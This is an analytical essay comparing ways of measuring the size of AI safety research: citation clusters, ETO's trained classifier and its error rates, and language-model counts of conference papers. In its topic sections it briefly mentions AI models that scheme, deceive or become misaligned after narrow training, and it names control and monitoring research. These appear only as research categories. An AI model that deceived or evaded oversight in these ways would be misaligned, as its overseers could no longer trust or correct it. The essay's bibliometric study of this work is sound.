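CSET's clusters come from its Map of Science, which covers the world's research in all fields. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, removed duplicates, and kept about 109 million articles that had at least one traceable citation or reference. An algorithm then sorted the articles that had both a citation and a reference, about 55 million, into clusters.

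The algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share that would fall there by chance. Suppose two clusters each have half of all the link ends, and 90% of the links stay inside one cluster or the other. Chance alone would keep 50% inside, so the modularity is 0.4. Rahkovsky and colleagues set the algorithm to produce clusters of several hundred articles on average. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moved each of its articles, along with each article they had held back, to the remaining cluster with which it had the most citation links. That left 126,915 clusters.

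### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research on this map. They defined it as technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended AI behaviour, which excluded law, politics and social science. They read three overviews of the field and chose three areas. Robustness research tries to keep systems working in unusual or hostile conditions. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable. In reward learning, a system learns what its goal should be, often from a person, instead of following a goal written by its designers.

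They then chose 25 keywords, including "adversarial example", "interpretab" with any ending, "inverse reinforcement learning" and "corrigibility". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it throughout machine learning. The list includes neither "AI safety" nor "safe AI", so it shares no terms with Azmi and colleagues' search string.

Toner and Acharya used keywords to select clusters rather than individual papers. They kept every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers, which gave them 42 candidates. A keyword search for "adversarial examples" misses a paper that only calls them "evasion attacks", but that paper is still in the cluster if it cites the same work as its neighbours. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a similar search for research on trustworthy AI, in which Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco required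 25% of a cluster's articles to match and found 18 clusters. A higher threshold lets in fewer irrelevant clusters, but it can exclude relevant ones whose authors use other words.

Next, Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each of the 42 clusters. They dropped clusters on subjects such as visual navigation, electronic health records and spelling correction, leaving 13. The keyword "error correction" may have brought in the papers on spelling correction.

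For each of the thirteen clusters, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within 10 percentage points. They discarded clusters where the share was below 40%. This removed five clusters, all from the interpretability keywords, with estimated shares of 12% to 28%. One was on data visualisation and another on designing robots whose movements people can anticipate. A third had no theme they could identify, and included papers on negotiation and English classes. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

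| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
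| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to teach robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Toner and Acharya give two different estimates for each of the last two clusters and do not explain the difference. Multiplying the number of papers in each cluster by the share that is relevant gives a total of between about 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers.

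They compare the 15,197 papers with more than 1.9 million in clusters made up mostly of AI research, and conclude that safety research may be less than 1% of the total. They acknowledge that this figure is rough. The eight clusters include some irrelevant papers but leave out safety research scattered through other clusters, as well as whole topics that they did not search for. ETO later picked out prominent clusters of safety research for *The state of global AI safety research*, and the themes of those clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

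### Adversarial examples and the three areas

Adversarial examples dominate the three robustness clusters. All three contain some research on them, and the largest, which holds 29% of all the papers in the brief, contains almost nothing else. The two most cited robustness papers are early studies of adversarial examples, from 2014 and 2015. The 2014 paper showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the topic's prestige has led researchers to neglect related problems.

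Most work on adversarial examples failed Riedel and Deibel's motive test, but this work is the largest group of papers in Toner and Acharya's count. A topic test therefore includes many papers that a motive test excludes.

The same disagreement arises over reward learning. Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit for AI safety and called their decision to include it borderline. Much of the research in those clusters is about robots that copy human demonstrations, and it often aims to make a robot respond better to its user. The most cited paper is a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration. The area grew more steadily than the other two.

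The United States published the most in all three areas. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014. American and Chinese output in robustness both grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, and the United States stayed clearly ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was close behind the United States, and China was much further back. The European Union was also second in reward learning, though its output there had grown little in recent years, and China had risen to third.

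Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may partly explain Europe's strength in interpretability. Some lawyers read the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the prospect of having to provide explanations may have encouraged research. This is plausible but untested. Europe also came second in reward learning, which the law does not concern, so the law could probably explain at most how close Europe came to first place in interpretability.

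The Chinese figures need more caution. Toner and Acharya repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters. They inferred that Chinese researchers either publish this work in English or cite enough English papers to be in the same clusters. A third possibility is that the map is missing some Chinese-language work. By Rahkovsky and colleagues' counts, about 34% of documents with Chinese titles were in a cluster, against 58% of those with English titles. This would lower the Chinese totals in every area, so it does not easily explain why China was so much weaker in interpretability than in robustness, and that contrast is more reliable than either total.

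### The cluster on AI risks and futures

Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers that plainly dealt with AI safety as an idea. They excluded it from their candidates because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers, but described it in an appendix. They called it "a grab bag", with philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence, some technical safety research, and studies of public opinion and futurism. They judged 41% of it relevant, just enough to have passed their final test.

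Its most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Two of the four predate most of the field, and three are books for a general audience. Much of the literature that discusses AI safety by name therefore fell outside the eight clusters, since a philosopher's paper about AI is not a technical AI paper.

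### Why small literatures form no cluster

A new or isolated subject may have too few citation links to form its own cluster, and even a well-linked subject can be lost if it is small. Suppose that 40 papers on corrigibility cite one another heavily. Because the minimum cluster size is 50, the method moves them to their nearest neighbours, perhaps a cluster of 1,000 papers on reinforcement learning, where they make up less than 4% of the total. If no other paper in that cluster uses a keyword, the cluster fails the 5% test and none of the 40 papers is counted. A plain keyword search would have found all of them, since each contains the word "corrigibility".

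Rahkovsky and colleagues discarded more than half of the documents in their merged data because those documents had no traceable citations or references. A paper with references but no citations yet can join a cluster after other papers have formed it, but it doesn't affect which clusters exist. A group of researchers who mostly cite web pages and forum posts would have few traceable links, however much they wrote.

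Even a well-cited subject may be spread over several clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked their method against review articles, which usually cover one topic, and found that on average only about 24% of the papers a review cited were in the same cluster as the review. Aiken and colleagues likewise warn that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to topics, so counting whole clusters will include some research on neighbouring topics and miss some of the subject.

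### Clusters that no longer exist

Toner and Acharya selected their clusters before CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* explains that the rebuild added data, adopted a more stable method and gave the clusters new numbers. Some change is unavoidable, since new papers cite old ones and alter the network. The clusters in Toner and Acharya's brief no longer existed when it appeared in February 2022, but they printed the number of the most similar new cluster beside each old one.

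Those replacements are now out of date too. In 2025 ETO began to group articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations, because citation links alone had sometimes put unrelated subjects together. In *Big changes to the Map of Science*, ETO warns readers to treat the nearly 92,000 resulting clusters as new, with no one-to-one match to the old ones. Comparing the 2022 count with a count from the current map therefore would not measure growth.

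The new method still favours older research. According to ETO's *Documentation*, only articles more than 1,000 days old help form clusters, and ETO then adds younger articles to the clusters they are most strongly connected to. The last rebuild was in December 2025, so only articles from before about March 2023 could shape the present map. Most research on chatbot safety is newer, so ETO has placed it in clusters formed by earlier papers.

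## A trained classifier applied to all AI research

A trained classifier labels each article based on its own text, so it can identify a safety paper before anyone cites it, and a subject with only 40 papers can't be absorbed into a larger cluster. ETO has had such a classifier since 2023. Its staff wrote a definition of AI safety research, labelled a few thousand articles by hand, trained a program on those labels, and applied it to all the English-language AI articles in the database that ETO shares with CSET. The program labels about 2% of them as safety research.

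### The definition

ETO had no accepted definition of safety research to use, so it wrote one with specialists at CSET and revised it while staff tested it on real articles. The definition covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The reasoning is that a system can do well on its developers' tests and then fail in use, because real data differ from the test data or because someone feeds it malicious inputs.

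The definition covers research on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, badly specified rewards, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, testing of deployed systems, and systems that work alongside people. Training for users or developers can also qualify if it affects how a system behaves. An author's motives don't matter, so the robustness papers that Riedel and Deibel argued about with Steinhardt would easily qualify.

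The exclusions are less predictable. Research agendas ordinarily don't count as AI safety research, and neither do studies of the field itself, including bibliometric ones. Most work on protecting privacy in machine learning doesn't count either, nor does research that uses AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as crime. Fairness research can count if it offers a method for making a system satisfy a particular definition of fairness, but not if it argues about what fairness means. Policy research is less likely to qualify, because most of it concerns the incentives of companies and governments rather than the systems themselves. Harms must follow directly from a deployed system, so a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government doesn't qualify.

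These rules, applied strictly, might exclude "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose main contribution is a list of open problems. They would probably also exclude much of the philosophical work in Toner and Acharya's "grab bag" cluster. ETO nevertheless calls its definition "broad by design" and warns that readers who care mainly about long-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

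### Eighty-three rules and one classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They gathered the articles from AI papers in general and from conferences, workshops and online repositories with some connection to safety. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the ETO labels on 75% of them. That agreement is less impressive given that two people who each marked a random third of the articles as safety research would agree on about 56%.

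To train the program on more than these few thousand examples, ETO used weak supervision, in which many crude rules replace human labelling. Staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and split the combined set into 15% for developing rules, 15% for the final test and 70% for training. They then wrote 83 rules, called labelling functions, each of which labels an article as safety research or not, or abstains. Of the 83, 69 look for words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue, or check the year of publication. The other 14 sort articles into groups with similar wording and base the label on the group.

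A hypothetical rule might vote yes whenever an abstract mentions "distribution shift". ETO kept only rules that reached at least 74% precision on the development articles. About five rules voted on the average article, and they conflicted on roughly one article in ten. Software then merged the votes into one provisional label for each training article. ETO trained a logistic regression on those labels, the same kind of model that Kirchner and colleagues used.

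The 74% is a minimum for single rules, not the accuracy of the finished classifier. ETO reports that the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the test articles, which gives an F1 of 76.3% for safety articles. Aiken and colleagues report an F1 of 77% for the group's cybersecurity classifier and 93% for its classifier of research on large language models, a topic whose boundary is presumably easier to draw.

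ETO also reports an F1 of 82.5% averaged over both labels, which is consistent with its other scores only if about 31% of the test articles were safety research. The classifier must then have wrongly accepted about 13% of the other articles and matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the whole test set, compared with 75% for other CSET researchers. The comparison is loose because the articles differed, but the classifier may have learned the habits of one small group of readers as well as the definition they were applying. If each part of the split received a proportional share of the hand-labelled articles, the test set contained only about 420 of them, and chance alone could move the recall by seven points either way.

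The safety classifier is applied only to articles that ETO's separate AI classifier, trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, has already labelled as AI research. A philosopher's essay on superintelligence can therefore be excluded before the safety classifier is applied.

The other is that some of the rules use the year of publication. ETO's documentation does not list the rules or explain how the year-based ones vote. If any of them treat recent articles as likelier to be safety research, part of the measured growth comes from the rules. The classifier's age may create the opposite bias. It dates from the first half of 2023, and ETO's log of major changes mentions no retraining since, so its rules may miss safety papers that use newer vocabulary, especially papers about chatbots.

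### The 2% figure

ETO publishes the results in its *Research Almanac*, a public dashboard, and last updated the site on 11 August 2026. Each edition covers six years, and three are relevant here. Figures marked "implied" are calculated from the Almanac's tables.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Share of AI research | Average citations (safety / all AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
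| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 33 / 16 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 2% | 28 / 16 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | – | about 3% (implied) | – |

ETO published the first set of figures in 2024 and the second in 2025, in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which also noted an especially big jump in 2023. In the current edition, ETO credits American organisations with 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's figures for Chinese AI research similarly imply about 1.84 million AI articles overall.

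Safety output grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, to 4.15 times its starting level. AI research as a whole grew by 121%, to 2.21 times its starting level, and totaled about 1.2 million articles over the six years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Dividing the rounded totals gives a safety share of 2.5%, which ETO reports as 2%. Because safety output grew faster, its share of a single year's papers nearly doubled. If both grew at a steady pace, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. The 2% figure is a six-year average, so it was already out of date as a measure of the current share when it appeared.

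The totals of 30,000 and 45,000 cover six-year periods that share five years, and the later period replaces a small early year with a large recent one, so the increase doesn't mean that the field grew by half in a year. The underlying data also changed between editions. In December 2024 Aiken and colleagues listed six sources for the database, including Web of Science, a large commercial index. ETO now lists five, without Web of Science. In October 2025 ETO also replaced its software for matching authors to organisations, which affects the country figures more than the totals.

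Late indexing probably makes the growth figures too low, because they compare the first year with the last. ETO warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, and it keeps adding older papers as its sources supply them.

For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models, nearly 200,000 on medical uses of AI, and roughly 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology. Safety, broadly defined, has more than twice as many articles as autonomy and fewer than half as many as large language models. An article can count towards more than one of these totals.

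Safety articles also receive more citations than AI articles in general, an average of 28 against 16 in ETO's 2025 figures. Geography may explain part of the gap, since Americans write a larger share of safety papers than of AI papers, and American papers receive more citations. It can't explain all of it, because American safety articles also average more citations than American AI articles as a whole, 48 against 34 in ETO's current figures. Averages like these depend heavily on a few famous papers.

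Semafor reported the 2% figure from the 2024 analysis as an exclusive in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The reporter noted that CSET, ETO's parent, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose backer Dustin Moskovitz is a major advocate of AI safety. But ETO chose a broad definition of safety research. A funder's influence should have pushed it towards a narrow one, because a smaller share would strengthen the case for funding more safety research. The reporter also questioned whether 30,000 papers was so few for such a new technology.

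*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) estimates that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. It uses this estimate as evidence that humanity puts far less into safety than into making AI more powerful.

### When almost every article is irrelevant

The 2% is the share of articles that the classifier labels as safety research, and some of those labels are wrong. The number of wrong labels depends mostly on the false positive rate, the fraction of irrelevant articles that the classifier accepts. The example below uses invented error rates because ETO's documentation gives error rates only for its hand-labelled articles.

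Suppose there are 2.25 million AI articles, the number that would make 45,000 exactly 2%. (The real number for 2018 to 2023 was probably lower.) Suppose also that 1.5% of them, or 33,750, are safety research. With a recall of 80%, the classifier correctly labels 27,000 of these as safety research. With a false positive rate of 0.8%, it also mislabels 17,730 of the other 2,216,250 articles. It therefore labels about 44,700 articles as safety research, or 2% of the total, but only about 60% of those labels are correct, even though it rejects more than 99% of the irrelevant articles.

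If both error rates are known, the true share can be recovered. The measured share has two parts, the safety articles found and the irrelevant ones let in:

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example this is (1.988% − 0.8%) / (80% − 0.8%) = 1.5%. The formula comes from epidemiology, where tests for rare diseases have the same problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this adjustment to language models that grade text.

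The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. The next table assumes a measured share of exactly 2%, a recall of 80% and the same 2.25 million articles. These error rates are invented too.

| False positive rate | True share | True number of safety articles | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 56,250 | 100% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 45,200 | 80% |
| 0.8% | 1.5% | 34,100 | 61% |
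| 1.2% | 1.0% | 22,800 | 41% |
| 1.6% | 0.5% | 11,500 | 20% |

A classifier that finds 80% of safety papers and wrongly accepts 0.4% of irrelevant articles gives almost exactly the right total, because its false positives are about as numerous as the safety papers it misses. If it accepts 1.6% of irrelevant articles, it overstates the size of the field about fourfold. Recall matters less. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, the true share would be 1.5% with 80% recall and 2.0% with 60% recall.

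With the real test scores (a false positive rate of 13.1% and a recall of 79.8%), the formula turns a measured share of 2% into an estimated true share of about minus 17%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, a 2024 paper on medical testing, notes this limitation of the method, which gives a negative estimate whenever the measured share is below the false positive rate.

The problem lies in the test set rather than the formula. Staff chose the pool of test articles because it might contain safety research, so it included many papers that were close to the topic but not about safety. The classifier is much more likely to accept these by mistake than a paper on detecting crop disease from drone photographs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on finding banned material on online platforms, describes how error rates from a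 conveniently assembled test set can differ from those in the population being measured, which makes the correction wrong. The recall estimate could also be off, because papers from safety workshops tend to use the field's own vocabulary, and the classifier may find them more easily than safety papers published elsewhere.

The measured share limits how high the false positive rate can be. A classifier that accepted 2% of irrelevant articles would report at least 2% even if no safety research existed, so the real rate must be lower. If recall is near 80%, the true share is between zero and 2.5%. It can't be close to zero, since Toner and Acharya's samples implied more than 12,000 relevant papers in eight clusters, mostly on subjects that ETO also counts.

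A constant false positive rate would make ETO's 315% growth figure too low, because false positives would increase only as fast as AI research does. Assuming steady growth from 2017 to 2022 and the invented rate of 0.8%, nearly half of the articles reported for 2017 would be mistakes, but only about a quarter of those for 2022. The correctly labelled articles would have increased almost sixfold, compared with the reported 4.15-fold increase. A false positive rate that rose over time, for instance because ordinary AI papers began to mention trust and robustness more often, could make the growth figure too high.

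Outsiders could check much of this, because ETO publishes the classifier's yes-or-no safety label for works in OpenAlex in the Emerging Technology Overlay, a free dataset that it updates monthly. Reading 400 randomly chosen articles labelled as safety research would measure precision on the real corpus to within about five percentage points, and so show roughly how many of the 45,000 belong there. Recall is again harder to measure. In the invented example, someone who read 1,000 rejected articles would expect to find only about three missed papers.

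A better plan is to sample more heavily where missed papers are likely, such as among rejected articles that contain a safety keyword, and then weight each sampled article in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* uses this kind of weighting to estimate error rates for the whole population.

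## Counts of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

ETO's error rates are hard to check because its corpus holds more than a million articles. The papers accepted by machine learning conferences form a much smaller corpus. Each conference publishes a list of them, so nobody needs a keyword search to find them, and each paper appears once, under one year. A language model can read every title and abstract. However, such a count covers only work that researchers submitted and reviewers accepted.

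### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes are AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The compilers describe the AI safety class as "frontier & misalignment", meaning the most capable models and the danger that they pursue the wrong goals. This class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

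This definition is much narrower than ETO's, which includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. For 2019 to 2024, the Tracker has 585 safety papers, while ETO's classifier labels about 56,000 articles as safety research. Most of that gap arises because the Tracker covers only three conferences, which publish a small fraction of the world's AI research. The shares are closer, with safety papers making up 1.9% of the Tracker's papers for those years and roughly 3% of ETO's articles.

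| Year | Safety's share | Papers labelled as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, as the total number of papers at the conferences grew 4.4-fold and the share about safety grew 25-fold. The conferences were already growing before 2019. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown tenfold over that decade.

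NeurIPS 2026, scheduled for 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026), is too recent to be in the Tracker. The 111-fold figure therefore compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026). If it accepts the same number this year and safety's share holds, the 2026 total will be about 1,440 safety papers, or 160 times the 2019 number, and the conferences will have grown 6.4-fold instead of 4.4-fold. The share should change less, because the compilers found similar shares at all three conferences.

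The 25-fold rise in the share is measured from a starting point of nine papers. Since 2020, the share has grown about 12-fold. It has grown more than fivefold since 2023, which is a more reliable starting point because there were 101 safety papers that year. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

Misclassification can't easily explain the growth. The compilers report neither precision nor recall, but the 2019 count limits how high the model's false positive rate could have been that year. Even if all nine papers it labeled as safety papers were mislabeled, the rate would be only 0.33%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers labeled as safety papers in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may have risen, though, since ordinary papers on language models now mention alignment or harmful outputs in passing. The compilers published their prompt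 and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so a reader could check a few hundred in an afternoon.

### A second count, with ten conferences

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four are machine learning conferences (the Tracker's three and AAAI), three deal with language processing, and three with ethics and society. Only 2.5% of the papers come from the ethics and society conferences. They left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so they probably missed some tests of model safety.

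Silva and Oduro classified the papers with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first sorted them into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else, with instructions to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. A later version of the same model then read each candidate with a prompt of about 4,100 words and rated safety as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where safety was a side note, which left 2,182. The same procedure gave them 4,226 papers on ethics.

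Unlike the Tracker's compilers, Silva and Oduro tested their labels. Gemma 4, a model from a different family, labelled samples of the papers again with the same prompts. The two sets of labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper, and for 85% on whether its concern was more than a side note. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for the first question and only 0.46 for the second. The second kappa is low partly because 77% of the candidates pass, so two labellers would often agree by chance. A measure less sensitive to this gives 0.79. Still, Silva and Oduro call the second label their weakest, and it is the closest to the motive test that Riedel and Steinhardt argued over.

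One of the two authors then judged the 131 labels the models disagreed on, and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. This check is useful, but it can't catch papers that both models mislabeled in the same way.

Silva and Oduro's results closely match the Tracker's. They put safety's share of accepted papers at 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, compared with the Tracker's 0.7%, 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%. This agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because the two projects have much in common. The Tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their four classes have almost the same names. If a shared definition leaves out some kinds of safety paper, both counts will miss them.

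One of those blind spots probably inflates the growth. Silva and Oduro's rules class attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. As robustness researchers moved from the first to the second, their work began to count as safety research. Attacks and defences of this kind make up a quarter of the safety papers, so the rule can't account for most of the increase, but a definition built around highly capable models was bound to find few papers in 2020.

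A broader definition of safety changes the counts considerably. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who count robustness, verification, uncertainty and all explainability as safety. Of 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first model classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed more closely on ethics, where their labels matched for 81% of the papers.

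### What the papers are about

Both projects also gave every safety paper a main topic. Among these topics, red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Agent foundations is theory about what goals and rational action are. Control covers measures that keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

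| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
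| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Auditing | – | 13 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability comes first in both columns, partly because Silva and Oduro count interpretability research as safety whenever it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the paper studies a toy model or doesn't mention any danger.

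The lowest counts in the table are stranger. Control and model organisms are prominent subjects among people who work on AI safety, yet the three conferences published nine papers on one and five on the other in eight years. There are three plausible explanations, and the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Reviewers may reject control papers more often than other papers. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so nine accepted control papers would imply some 30 to 45 submissions at the usual rate. If reviewers disliked them, there could have been hundreds of submissions. ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews, so running the Tracker's prompt over the rejected submissions would show whether this happened at one conference.

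Authors may also send their work elsewhere, such as to workshops. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops this year from 454 valid proposals, and several were already inviting submissions in August, but neither count of safety papers includes workshop papers. The Tracker's compilers warn that a large part of safety research never reaches a main conference, and they present their data as a measure of how safety is entering mainstream AI research. In a comment on Transformer, an AI newsletter, an insider wrote that most scholars at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences, and that the others work on things academics find uninteresting. If this one person's impression is right, the first two explanations overlap, because people don't submit papers that they expect reviewers to reject.

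The classifier is more suspect than either. The topic lists mix methods, such as interpretability and red-teaming, with risks, such as scheming and biorisk, but each paper gets only one main topic. If researchers train a model to deceive and then look for the deception inside the network, their paper could fit under model organisms, scheming, or interpretability, and the largest category is the easiest choice. Control papers usually test a monitor or safeguard, and each of those is also a separate topic.

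Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow antisocial task makes a language model behave badly in general, is a recent example of how much this could matter. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a hand-curated review of research in 2025, lists 17 papers on it, nearly all of which produce misbehaving models in order to study them. That is more than three times as many papers as in the Tracker's entire model organisms category, though the comparison is rough because the review isn't limited to conferences.

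The counts for small categories are also unstable. The Tracker has five times as many papers on dangerous-capability evaluations as Silva and Oduro found, and its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, probably don't explain all of the difference. Silva and Oduro's finding that control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk together make up 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, is therefore shaky. They infer that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. But people often do interpretability or oversight research because they worry about those risks, and a single topic label can't record that motive. The Tracker's compilers wanted to score papers for relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

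### How the mix has changed

Silva and Oduro report that interpretability, which they group with monitoring, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and that agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Over the same years, work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%.

Most of the large changes in share reflect small paper counts. The safety class had only 34 papers in 2020, compared with 1,282 in 2025. Interpretability grew roughly 22-fold, from 19 papers (55.9%) to about 417 (32.5%), and lost share only because work on chatbots grew faster. Agent foundations hardly changed, going from six papers (17.6%) to about eight (0.6%), which fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that theoretical work appears mostly on the Alignment Forum. Silva and Oduro mark the years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

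In the Tracker's data, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The difference probably again comes from where each count draws the line between safety and reliability research, since a handful of papers on attacking image classifiers could change the order. The 2020 ranking is therefore too uncertain to rely on. From 2023 on, the two accounts are compatible. Interpretability leads, and topics that barely existed before chatbots, such as red-teaming language models, have grown alongside it.

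### Whose harms count

Silva and Oduro take their framework from Sylvia Wynter, a theorist in Black studies, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as representative of all humanity. They suspected that AI safety does something similar when it treats loss of control and weapons as catastrophes but racism as mere bias. They chose their narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which specify the harms that trigger action. They point out that most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

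They stated three expectations in advance, along with the results that would contradict each one. They expected research on racial harm to be absent from the conferences that publish safety research. They expected safety research to rely on measurements of models, and hardly ever on evidence from people or deployed systems. They also expected papers about racial harm to describe it in the language of ethics, even when safety measures had caused it.

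Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, 1,282 to 1,213. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, and about 1% study people. Only eight safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Only three of the 254 papers on race describe racial harm in safety terms. Several others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but they appeared as ethics work even though a safety measure caused the harm.

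Silva and Oduro's rules classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics, and they admit that this makes it "partly true by construction" that race research counts as ethics. They offer three measures meant not to depend on the classification: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary a paper uses, and where it was published. The first does depend on it, since the rules have already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. The other two are sounder. In particular, the concentration at three small conferences does not result from the rules about bias, although the models looked for race only in papers already labelled as safety or ethics.

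The comparison of harms has a similar problem. Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Their coding instructions exclude catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content", so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would not count as mentioning harm to people. A fairer rule would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since 37% of safety papers describe no harm of any kind.

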